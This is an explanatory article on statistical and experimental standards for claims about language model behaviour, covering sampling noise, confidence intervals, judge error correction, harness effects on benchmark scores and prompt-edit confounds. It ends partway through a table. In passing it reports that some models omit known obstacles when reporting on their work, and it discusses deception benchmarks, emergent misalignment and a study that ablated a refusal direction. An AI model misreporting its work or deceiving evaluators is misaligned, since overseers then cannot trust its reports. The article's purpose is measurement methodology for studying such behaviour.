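# Evidence standards for empirical claims about language model behaviour

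## What does a claim about a language model's behaviour assert?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more of it. It is built by training a neural network on a very large body of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on language models. People make claims about what these models do in research papers, in developers' reports on new models and in debates over regulation. They may claim, for example, that a model flatters its users, deceives them when a task gets hard, or solves nine puzzles out of ten. Evidence standards are the norms for judging how well observations support such a claim. These norms are still new for language models. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reviewed research on human-like failures such as deception and found that the field has not yet settled on a theory or on methods of evaluation,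 even though decisions about releasing and regulating models may rest on its results.

### From input to output

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The surrounding software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end. T is the temperature, which the operator sets. If only two tokens are possible and their probabilities at temperature 1 are 80% and 20%, the odds are 4 to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds to 16 to 1, and a temperature of 2 reduces them to 2 to 1. As T approaches zero, the probability of drawing the most likely token approaches 100%.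 Always choosing that token is called greedy sampling. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) note in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that greedy sampling is rare today, and that commercial models do not offer fully repeatable output even where users can adjust the sampling.

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. The probability of a behaviour is the sum of the probabilities of all responses that show it. There are too many such responses to list, so researchers estimate the sum from a sample of runs. A run is one sampled response or, for a model that works through a task in many steps, one complete episode. The behaviour rate is the share of runs that show the behaviour. A single transcript records one run, and another run under the same conditions may differ.

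The user's message is only part of the text that the model continues. Developers usually put a system prompt before it, which is a block of instructions that the user often cannot see. Many current models also write out their working before they answer, and this reasoning trace becomes part of the text from which the answer follows. Between the incoming tokens and the outgoing scores, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, can read and alter the activations, but a customer of a hosted product cannot. Hosted products may also add web search, filters and a memory of past conversations, and Michaelov and colleagues doubt that "language model" is still the right name for the whole system. A run's setting is everything that stays fixed around it, including the model version, system prompt, sampling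 settings, tools and software.

### The parts of a claim

Gupta and colleagues give the bare form of a behavioural claim: in a given setting, by a given method of evaluation, a behaviour occurs at some rate. With the model named, it becomes: model M, in setting S, scored by method E, does B at rate p. (The version is strictly part of the setting, but most claims are about a named model, so it gets its own letter.)

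In an invented example, a shop tests a support assistant once on each of 100 customer messages about returns. Every reply should warn the customer of the refund deadline, but the assistant omits the warning in 12 runs. The shop then adds the line "be brief" to the system prompt and repeats the test on the same messages, and the assistant omits the warning in 31 runs. Here M is the version of the model behind the assistant, S includes the system prompt with or without the extra line, E is whoever or whatever checks the replies, B is the omission, and p is 12% without the line and 31% with it.

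A claim that leaves out M may describe something that no longer exists. Michaelov and colleagues cite a comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which found that performance at identifying prime numbers varied by up to 60% between versions of the same product. OpenAI has since withdrawn both GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the test on them.

The scoring method can affect a result as much as the model does. Gupta and colleagues scored one fixed set of responses with different judges, which are language models that grade another model's output. They varied the judge's version, the way of combining scores, and whether a score exactly on the threshold counted as misaligned, meaning roughly harmful or hostile to people. The share of misaligned responses ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Two papers could therefore differ by a factor of three on this measure even if their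 models were the same.

Changing the method sometimes changes the behaviour being tested. To test whether a model grasps grammar, a researcher can compare the probabilities it gives to a correct sentence and a nearly identical incorrect one, or show it both sentences and ask which is correct. According to Michaelov and colleagues, asking the model also tests its ability to answer questions about language, and favours larger models with more training in following instructions.

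B needs a definition because everyday words such as "deception" cover too many behaviours. Gupta and colleagues offer two workable definitions of it. One counts false statements that earn the model a reward while it has access to the correct information; the other counts outputs that systematically lower an evaluator's accuracy. A model that keeps making the same honest mistake meets only the second definition. Without p, a reader cannot tell whether the behaviour is common or rare. Because p is an average over the inputs tested, the shop's 12% applies only to those 100 messages. Another hundred, with more angry customers or fewer simple questions, could give a different figure.

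### One model, two scores

Claims that leave out the setting have lately caused much confusion, as the example of ARC-AGI-3 shows. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games on a grid, which the nonprofit ARC Prize uses to test AI models. The games come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. In November 2026 ARC Prize announced two scores, 100.0% and 70.3%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

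The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the difference. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The provider adapter uses features designed by the model's developer to preserve hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. The standard harness shows how models compare under identical, sparse conditions, while the adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its developer intended it to use. Both results are useful, but they can rank models in opposite orders, as they do when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is added to the comparison using the scores that Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

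| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (best scores) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

"GPT-6.2 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 on ARC-AGI-3" is therefore true with the adapter and false without it. Mixing the two setups also distorts comparisons over time. ARC Prize's *Results* page has a single column for ARC-AGI-3, with 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, but the July score comes from the standard harness and the September score from the adapter. On the standard harness alone, the score rose from about 8% to 62.7%, a steep but smaller increase.

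The high score belongs to the model and the harness together, although the title of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* suggests that the harness alone was responsible. When OpenAI gave the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol much the same harness features, that model reached only 38.3% on the public games, which ARC Prize considers harder than the set behind the official scores.

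A reported percentage also needs its method stated. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that 100% means finishing every level of every game in no more actions than the human baseline, which ARC Prize sets at the median for people who completed the level. The score is therefore not the share of games won. To get their 99%, they ran one model on all the games, ran a second model on those that scored below 80, and kept the higher score for each game. They state this rule openly, but it produces a different quantity from the score of one model playing once. ARC Prize bases its verified scores on a single run, without averaging across runs, so small gaps in its figures mean little. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% at high reasoning effort and 98.6% at the maximum, which is no reason to think that more reasoning hurt.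 The gap between harnesses is better supported, since it appeared at all six effort levels and was never smaller than 35 points.

### Five kinds of claim

The weakest claim one can make about a behaviour is that it can happen. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. One correct proof establishes that the model can produce such a proof, however often it fails elsewhere, but not how often it will succeed. When OpenAI announced a batch of solved problems in August 2026 without listing the failed attempts, Gary Marcus, in *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics* (2026), complained of "a numerator without a denominator". This is a fair objection to any claim about the success rate, but it does not cast doubt on the proofs.

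A claim about a rate includes a denominator, the set of responses the rate is calculated over. Gupta and colleagues trained an open model, Llama 3.1-8B, on harmless statements of unpopular taste in art and design, and found that 5.88% of its coherent responses were misaligned. They excluded garbled responses before calculating the percentage, so the figure is not a share of all the model's responses.

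Other claims compare how often a behaviour occurs in different models or conditions. OpenAI's safety report on the GPT-6.2 models, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), describes them as more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. A comparison like this can be correct even when the measured rates are wrong. If a judge misses half of each model's omissions, both rates will be too low, but their order will be the same. But if the judge misses more omissions in one model's style of writing, the measured rates can differ even when the true rates are equal.

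A causal claim about a behaviour asserts what would happen to it if one factor changed and everything else stayed the same. OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol tested a claim of this kind. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The same model played the same games, so the harness is the natural explanation for the increase. However, the reported scores cover only the original settings and both changes together, so they do not show how much each change contributed. OpenAI also counted the limit in tokens rather than characters, a change it considers minor for this material. The scores therefore support a causal claim about the changes as a package.

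The last kind of claim names an internal process that produces the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues, who found a direction, or particular pattern of numbers, in the activations of several open models that seemed to govern whether the model refuses a harmful request. When they removed it, the refusals disappeared, while scores on general ability tests changed little. Those tests matter because a model damaged across the board might also stop refusing.

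Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next. A single instance is compatible with almost any rate, and a rate in one setting is compatible with any rate in another. A difference between settings may come from anything that differs between them, and a cause in the input may act through many different processes inside the model. Access to the model also limits which claims can be supported. Michaelov and colleagues accept a hosted product as sufficient for showing that something can happen. For rates and comparisons, they want at least a version that stays fixed. They rule out hosted products for claims about internal mechanisms because customers cannot see the model's activations.

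In the refund case, a single reply without the warning shows that the assistant can omit it. The first test puts the omission rate at 12% for those messages and that prompt, and the second suggests that omissions are more frequent with "be brief" added. It is harder to tell whether the request for brevity is responsible, because any extra line might have increased omissions. The shop could check this with a control edit, a change of similar size that should make no difference. The two counts, 12 and 31, would be the same whether the model had never registered the deadline or had registered it and left it out to save space.

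## How do you measure how often a model does something?

The shop counted 12 omitted warnings in 100 runs. If it repeated the test, it might count 9 or 16, because the software draws tokens at random. The count could also be wrong because whoever checked the replies missed some omissions or failed to recognise a warning in unusual wording. More runs reduce the random error but not the checking error, so anyone measuring the rate has to deal with each separately.

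A single transcript can show that a model did something, but it is almost no evidence of how often the model does it, especially because people choose which transcripts to publish. Someone may have run the assistant 200 times and posted only the one strange reply.

### Variation at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee the same output every time. Greedy sampling is deterministic in principle, but the token scores can shift slightly between runs.

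The shift starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a common 16-bit number format for running language models. Just above 1, BF16 numbers are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.0016 to 1 changes nothing, and neither does adding 0.0027 after that. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, their sum of 0.0043 is large enough to round the total up to the next BF16 number.

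This usually doesn't change the text, because one token is much more likely than the rest. It matters when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one computer configuration, but 46.64% and 46.65% on another. Greedy sampling therefore picked "know" on the first and "have" on the second, and the rest of each answer continued from that word.

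One study tested four models on 12 configurations, combining two types of graphics processor, two processor counts and three batch sizes. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the accuracy of one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the configurations, even though all runs used temperature zero. Those runs used a 16-bit number format, BF16, and the variation disappeared with 32-bit arithmetic. On MATH500, a 500-problem test, the same model varied by only about 1 point in BF16. Variation is thus largest when the reasoning traces are long, which gives more chances for a near-tie between possible next tokens, and the test is small, so that each changed answer moves the score a lot.

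Customers of a hosted model can see this variation even when they send identical requests, because the service processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), identified changing server load, which changes the batch size, as the main reason that hosted models vary at temperature zero. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of the company's work, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different completions, and only one after the company made the calculation independent of batch size. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that the computation can be fully deterministic for a given batch, but users don't control which batch their requests are in.

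Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, isolated the effect of batching by running a small model on the same 32,640 token choices twice alone and once in a batch of 32. The two solo runs agreed on every token, while the batch changed 62 of them, or 0.19%. In all 62 cases the top two scores had been almost equal. Even this low rate adds up over a whole answer. In their experiments on school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the answers differed somewhere between the solo and batched runs, before any further training to reduce the effect. The effect also vanished at certain text lengths, so a laboratory that tested its system at 512 tokens could wrongly conclude that its results would also be repeatable at 256. Using 32-bit arithmetic, or software that adds in the same order whatever the batch, reliably fixes the problem, but either can roughly double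 the computation required.

A run at temperature zero may be perfectly repeatable, but it doesn't measure how the model behaves at its normal temperature. Suppose a model's first token decides whether it refuses a request. If the probability of refusal is 20%, the model never refuses at temperature zero, and if it is 60%, the model always refuses. For this reason, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which set out the basic statistics for testing language models, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In one of Miller's examples, lowering the temperature to zero raises the same model's average score from 67% to 75%. It is better to test at the temperature users will get and calculate how much the result could vary.

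### The margin of error

If n runs are independent, the standard error of the measured rate p, roughly its typical distance from the true rate, is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For 12 omissions in 100 runs, the standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 100), or 3.2 percentage points. The textbook 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 5.6% to 18.4%. The "95%" means that if the shop repeated its test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should include the true rate.

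With small samples, 95% intervals contain the true rate less than 95% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true rates in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the textbook interval for large samples.) With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. The method fails when a behaviour occurs in none or all of the runs, because p(1 − p) is then zero and so is the width of the interval. Twenty runs without the behaviour would be treated as proof that it never happens.

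Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The textbook method calculates the standard error once, from the measured rate. Wilson's method instead tries every possible true rate, calculates the standard error which that rate would have, and keeps the rate if the measurement lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving for the two ends gives

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96

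The shop's assistant omitted the warning in 12 of 100 replies, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 7.0% to 19.8%. Its true omission rate may be as low as about one reply in fourteen or as high as about one in five. The interval narrows roughly with the square root of the number of runs, so halving its width takes about four times as many runs.

Many safety claims concern behaviours that never appeared in the test. Suppose the shop also looked for insults and found none in 100 replies. If the true rate is p, the chance of n replies without an insult is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, so the bound is about 3/n, or 3% here. An assistant that insulted 3% of customers would still pass the shop's test about one time in twenty. To lower the bound to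 1 in 10,000, the shop would need about 30,000 replies with no insults. The same arithmetic limits what passing any test suite can guarantee.

### More runs or more inputs

These formulas assume that each run uses a fresh, independent input. Inputs take work to write, while runs only cost computing time, so it is tempting to run a few inputs many times. But a model's rate differs from one input to the next, and repetition does nothing about that. Miller separates the two sources of variance in an average over n inputs with K runs each:

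Variance = ( Var(x) + E[σ²] / K ) / n

Here x is the model's true rate on a particular input, Var(x) is the variance of that rate between inputs, and E[σ²] is the average variance between runs on the same input. Raising K shrinks only the second term. In Miller's worked example, the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes Var(x) 1/12 and E[σ²] 1/6. Two runs per input then cut the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of inputs and running each once would halve the variance with the same total number of runs as running each original input twice.

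If the shop ran each of its 100 messages ten times, it would have 1,000 replies but still only 100 messages. Using n = 1,000 in the standard error formula would make the result look far more precise than it is. The shop should first average the ten replies to each message, then calculate the standard error from the 100 averages. Wang (2025) points out an exception in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. If only these particular inputs matter, as in an exam with a published list of questions, the difference between inputs is no longer a source of error.

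Separate inputs can also be so similar that they add little. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. The clustered standard error adds a term for every pair of scores in the same cluster:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum covers all ordered pairs of different questions i and j within a cluster, s is a score and s̄ is the overall average. If scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test, and got 1.34 points with clustering and 0.44 without. The threefold difference means the test was only as precise as one with about a ninth as many unrelated questions. On MGSM, which asks the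 same mathematics questions in many languages, the standard error nearly doubled. The adjustment needs a fair number of clusters to work, and Bowyer and colleagues found that the adjusted intervals were still unreliable in small tests.

### Comparing two rates

The shop mainly wants to know whether "be brief" made things worse, and here reusing the same inputs becomes an advantage. For two settings A and B,

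Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive if the messages that lead to an omission in one test also tend to do so in the other. Suppose 10 messages led to an omission in both tests, 2 only in the test without the extra line, and 21 only in the test with it. The totals are still 12 and 31, and the difference is 19 points. Ignoring the pairing would give a standard error of 5.7 points for this difference. The covariance is 0.10 − 0.12 × 0.31, or 0.063, and subtracting it twice lowers the standard error to 4.4 points. The 95% interval for the increase narrows from about 8–30 points to about 10–28 points. The shop gets this extra precision without additional runs, provided it has kept the result for each message as well as the totals.

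Wang measured how much pairing helps on real tests, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, is a typical case. For two models that solve about half of it, an unpaired comparison with one run per problem can only detect differences of at least 11 points. Pairing alone reduces this to 8, and so does averaging over many runs. Together they reduce it to between 2 and 4 points. The same problems are hard for similar models, so pairing cancels most of the variation between problems. Most of the remaining variation is between runs, and averaging removes it. Repeated runs therefore help much more in a paired comparison than in estimating a single model's rate.

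Wang also found a rule of thumb for readers who only have the published scores. When two models answer the same questions once each, the standard error of their difference is usually about as large as that of a single score. On a 500-question test where models score around 50%, that is 2.2 points, so a lead of less than about 4 points could easily be luck. (Someone who compares dozens of behaviours at once also has to allow for a few differences that cross such a line by chance.)

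### Right on average or right every time

An average does not show how failures are distributed, which may matter more for routine work. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. The prompts come in groups of four close variants. The best five of the 18 models they tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and the variants of a question. All five reached 100% when one correct answer in four tries was enough, so they almost never lacked the ability altogether.

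Multiplying probabilities accounts for some of the drop. If a model fails at random on 3% of its tries, the chance of four correct answers in a row is 0.97⁴, or about 89%. If it always fails on the same 3% of prompts and never on the others, it will answer 97% of prompts correctly four times in a row. Both models have the same average, but the second is much easier to work with because its user can learn which tasks to avoid.

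The scores don't show how often models get everyday questions wrong. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the exam consists of easy questions that models are known to get wrong. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit more questions that current models get wrong, which will keep the exam difficult and equally unrepresentative. The questions are clustered into only 136 families, so a single model's family score near 86% has a margin of about 6 points either way. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, so someone who uses a model only for text will probably see fewer failures.

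### Who decides what counts

All of these calculations depend on the scores being correct. The cheapest way to score is a code check, a short program that tests for something definite, such as whether an answer equals 42. It scores the same answer the same way every time, even when the score is wrong. If the shop's program searches for the word "deadline", it will mark "you have 30 days to send it back" as omitting the deadline and accept "don't worry about the deadline".

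People understand both sentences, but they disagree with one another on harder questions. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews a century of research on exam marking, starting with experiments in 1912 and 1913 in which teachers gave the same paper marks that were dozens of points apart. In a more recent study by Messer and colleagues, 28 graders marked programming assignments using shared criteria. Their agreement was close to zero, and individual graders were inconsistent even when re-marking the same work. Whether a reply mentions a refund deadline is much easier to judge than how good a student's program is, so the shop can expect better agreement. But many claims about models depend on words like "manipulative" or "evasive", which leave raters at least as much room to disagree.

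Language-model judges can read for meaning and score thousands of responses cheaply. Sensitivity and specificity describe the errors of a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts. Sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases it does not flag. Researchers estimate both by comparing the judge's verdicts with trusted human labels on a smaller calibration set. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting both kinds of error, with intervals clustered by question. It warns against using the consistency of a judge's verdicts as a substitute, since a judge can be consistently wrong.

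### Correcting for the judge's errors

With the two numbers in hand, a researcher can correct a measured rate. Let p be the true rate and q the share of responses that the judge flags. The flags consist of real cases that the judge caught and harmless responses that it flagged by mistake:

q = p × sens + (1 − p) × (1 − spec)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + spec − 1) / (sens + spec − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 8% of responses. The true rate is then (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.85, or about 3.5%. Of 1,000 responses, about 35 are real cases, and the judge flags about 32 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 965, or about 48. Most of its 80 flags are therefore wrong, even though it classifies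 about 95% of all responses correctly.

For rare behaviours, the corrected rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If the researchers estimated specificity from 100 harmless responses, of which the judge passed 95, its Wilson interval runs from 89% to 98%. At the upper end the corrected rate is nearly 7%, and at any specificity of 92% or less it is zero or negative. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends intervals that include the uncertainty from the calibration set as well as from the test. A small divisor also magnifies errors. The divisor is 0.85 in the example, but with a poor judge it might be 0.2, and a one-point error in q would then become a five-point error in p. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines this instability, along with the risk of using one calibration for several models. If two models both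 misbehave in 5% of runs, but a judge has a specificity of 0.95 on one model's answers and 0.90 on the other's, it will flag 9% of the first model's answers and 14% of the second's. Applying the same correction to both would make the models appear to misbehave at different rates.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to classify 65,704 pairs of comments, each from two reviewers of the same scientific paper, as similar or not. On 164 pairs with known labels, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968. To calculate the intervals, they simulated 10,000 repetitions of the study, each with a new draw of papers and new calibration results. They drew whole papers rather than individual pairs because pairs from the same paper form a cluster. The calibration set had no pairs in which both reviewers were human, so they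 had to assume that the judge's error rates were the same for those pairs, which they acknowledge they did not test.

No formula can correct the measured rate when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customers' transactions, reports a set of conversations in which the judge found no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23. Because q is zero in that case, the corrected rate is zero or negative, whatever the judge's sensitivity. Only people reading a sample of the unflagged conversations could have revealed the problem.

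### The same answers with different scores

The experiment in which Gupta and colleagues re-scored a fixed set of responses, and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, shows how such errors arise in practice. The responses came from the model that they had trained on unpopular taste in art and design. A judge rated each response from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values, and a coherent response counted as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30. The rate varied with the judge, the scoring method and the treatment of a score of exactly 30:

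| Judge and scoring method | 30 counts as misaligned | 30 does not count |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, most likely score | 9.62% | 3.72% |
| GPT-4o mini, weighted average | 5.88% | 5.88% |
| GPT-5 mini, single score | 12.87% | 8.02% |

The boundary matters so much because the judge often answers with exactly 30. On another set of responses, from a model trained on legal material, the same choice moved the rate from 26.87% to 42.00%. The weighted average avoids this problem because it weights the judge's 20 most likely answers by their probabilities, and the result is rarely a whole number. That makes the rate more stable but not necessarily more accurate. The experiment compared judges with one another, not with human labels, so it does not show which of the five rates is closest to the truth.

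Comparisons between models were more reliable. Gupta and colleagues also scored a model trained on harmless questions and answers about animal waste and similar subjects. It had a lower rate than the art-and-design model under every combination of judge and rule, although the gap ranged from 0.6 to 5.7 points. This supports their advice to treat such scores as relative. Another weakness, separate from the choice of judge, is that the responses came from only eight questions, each run 150 times. The art-and-design model's 918 coherent responses would give a narrow interval if they were independent, but they form eight clusters, and a different eight questions might have produced a quite different rate.

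### When agreement is not enough

Judges are usually checked against human labels, but people can agree on a label that the test does not justify. DeceptionBench is a set of 150 scenarios for testing whether models deceive, each with six versions of the prompt. Its developers reported 97.1% agreement with human raters. When Gupta and colleagues checked the scenarios by hand, they found 27 (18%) in which at least one version left out a fact that the model needed. In one, a client asks the model to present the tax authority with a certificate for a $50,000 donation. The judge's instructions include the fact that the client never made the donation, but the prompt leaves it out, so a model that presents the certificate is not knowingly deceiving anyone.

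A human rater with the same instructions as the judge would reach the same verdict, so their agreement would look excellent. The correction formula would not help, because the labels used to estimate its sensitivity and specificity would contain the same mistake. However, the 18% is a share of scenarios. If only one version of each of the 27 scenarios was faulty, the problem affects 3% of the 900 prompts. The missing fact is also easy to add.

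Researchers disagree about how much of this checking a study needs. The judge in the re-scoring experiment follows a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues on emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely. In an online discussion of the criticism, a developer of the original judge defended the decision not to calibrate it against human scores. The developer had read about 500 answers that the judge classified as misaligned, and had added the coherence score partly as a result. The developer wrote that calibration would probably have made the scores more reliable, but that it would have delayed the paper and added almost nothing to it. The developer also worried that such requirements encourage researchers to fill appendices with checks that nobody needs.

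Another participant replied that the omission had caused problems for researchers who reused the approach. A small change in the judge's prompt had moved the measured rate by around ten percentage points, and researchers had spent days looking for a bug in their code. The developer agreed that calibration would have helped later work, and that a claim such as "this intervention reduces emergent misalignment by 10%" needs a better judge.

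The defence is sound for a first demonstration. Reading the flagged answers exposes false alarms, and once a person has confirmed that enough of the answers are misaligned, the phenomenon exists. Any cases the judge missed only made it look rarer than it was. The defence does not support a later claim that training reduced the rate, because the training may have changed how the model phrases its misaligned answers. If the judge misses more of them as a result, the measured rate will drop just as it would after a real improvement.

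## How do you show that one change to the input caused a change in behaviour?

After the shop added "be brief" to its system prompt, the model left out the refund warning in 31 of 100 replies, up from 12. To find out whether the line caused the increase, the shop has to compare runs that differ only in that line. The shop is in a better position than a doctor testing a drug, because the model can answer the same message under both prompts without either run affecting the other, while a patient either takes the drug or doesn't.

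The shop first holds the rest of the setting constant. It then writes two system prompts that differ in one factor and runs both on the same 100 messages, each in a fresh conversation. It alternates between the two prompts or randomizes their order for each message, then compares the omission rates.

Alternating between the two prompts protects against changes over time. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, warns of studies in which the provider silently updates the model between two rounds of tests. If the shop ran the old prompt on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, the effect of an update on Monday night could be mistaken for an effect of the extra line. With alternating runs, an update affects both prompts about equally.

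Such an update would be a confound, meaning something that changes along with the factor under study and could explain the result instead. Lin describes a study of cultural differences that used Chinese prompts for simulated Chinese people and English prompts for simulated Americans, so any difference between the groups could have come from the language. The conference tutorial *Experimental Design and Analysis for AI Researchers* (Hermann, Hu and Mozer) gives the example of training one model on dataset X and a different model on dataset Y. The result can't show which dataset is better, because the models differ too.

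### An edit changes more than its target

The shop can keep its software fixed, but it can't change a prompt's meaning without changing its words. Adding "Be brief" gives the model a new instruction, but it also makes the prompt longer, introduces new tokens and may push earlier lines further from the customer's message. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) calls such an edit a compound treatment, a term from epidemiology for an intervention that makes several changes at once.

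A prompt can express the same factor in many ways. A researcher can present a patient as female with a pronoun, a first name or the line "gender: female", and the model may respond differently to each. If it does, "the effect of gender" has no single value. Causal inference usually assumes that every version of a treatment produces the same outcome, and Yang and colleagues argue that prompt edits violate this assumption.

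If the shop is only deciding whether to keep the line, the 19-point increase is enough, whatever the mechanism. But to find out whether requests for brevity make the assistant drop warnings, and so whether to avoid "keep it short" as well, it has to separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the rest of the edit.

An edit can also change what the model infers about things the prompt leaves out. Lin reports an experiment by Gui and Toubia in which a model simulated shoppers. When the price of a product rose from $5 to $8, the model treated competitors' prices and past prices as higher too, and over part of the range its simulated shoppers became more likely to buy as the price went up. Stating competitors' prices in the prompt would block that inference but also make those prices unusually prominent. Gui and Toubia got plausible demand curves by telling the model what the experiment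 varied, but a model that has been told the design may no longer answer as a shopper would.

### How much wording matters

In older models, tiny changes in wording could have large effects. Lin cites work by Oh and Demberg, who found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that GPT models had appeared to hold. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) mentions a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst wordings of a task for Llama-2-70B-chat. According to *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing only the separator between the worked examples in a prompt can move accuracy by 30 points.

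Newer models vary in how sensitive they are to edits that should not change the answer. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, made such edits to the questions of six multiple-choice tests. The most harmful kind of paraphrase lowered accuracy by an average of 0.38 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.66 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Typos, stray spaces and similar damage to words lowered accuracy more, by 6.49 and 9.32 points respectively. According to a judge model, 99.8% of a sample of the edited questions still contained all the crucial information, so lost information is unlikely to explain the drops.

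In that study, a single type of edit changed the ranking of models in 63% of cases. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, paraphrased six tests for 34 models and found that scores fell but rankings stayed fairly stable. The two findings are compatible because the 34 models' average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, and a change of a few points rarely reorders models that far apart.

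Sometimes rewording makes no measurable difference. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on dilemmas about what to protect, such as a watercolour or a dog left out in the rain. Another model rewrote the prompts, and the researchers discarded any rewrite that either of two judges rejected. On the remaining 262 prompts, they detected no reliable shift in the models' overall choices. Individual answers may still have changed, since switches in opposite directions cancel out in the overall rate. Because sensitivity to rewording depends heavily on the model, the task and the edit, researchers have to measure it in each new experiment.

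### Adding a control edit

The shop can do this by adding an irrelevant line with the same number of tokens, such as "It's Tuesday". Suppose it gets these results on the same 100 messages:

| Line added to the system prompt | Omitted warnings |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| "It's Tuesday" | 29 |
| "Be brief" | 31 |

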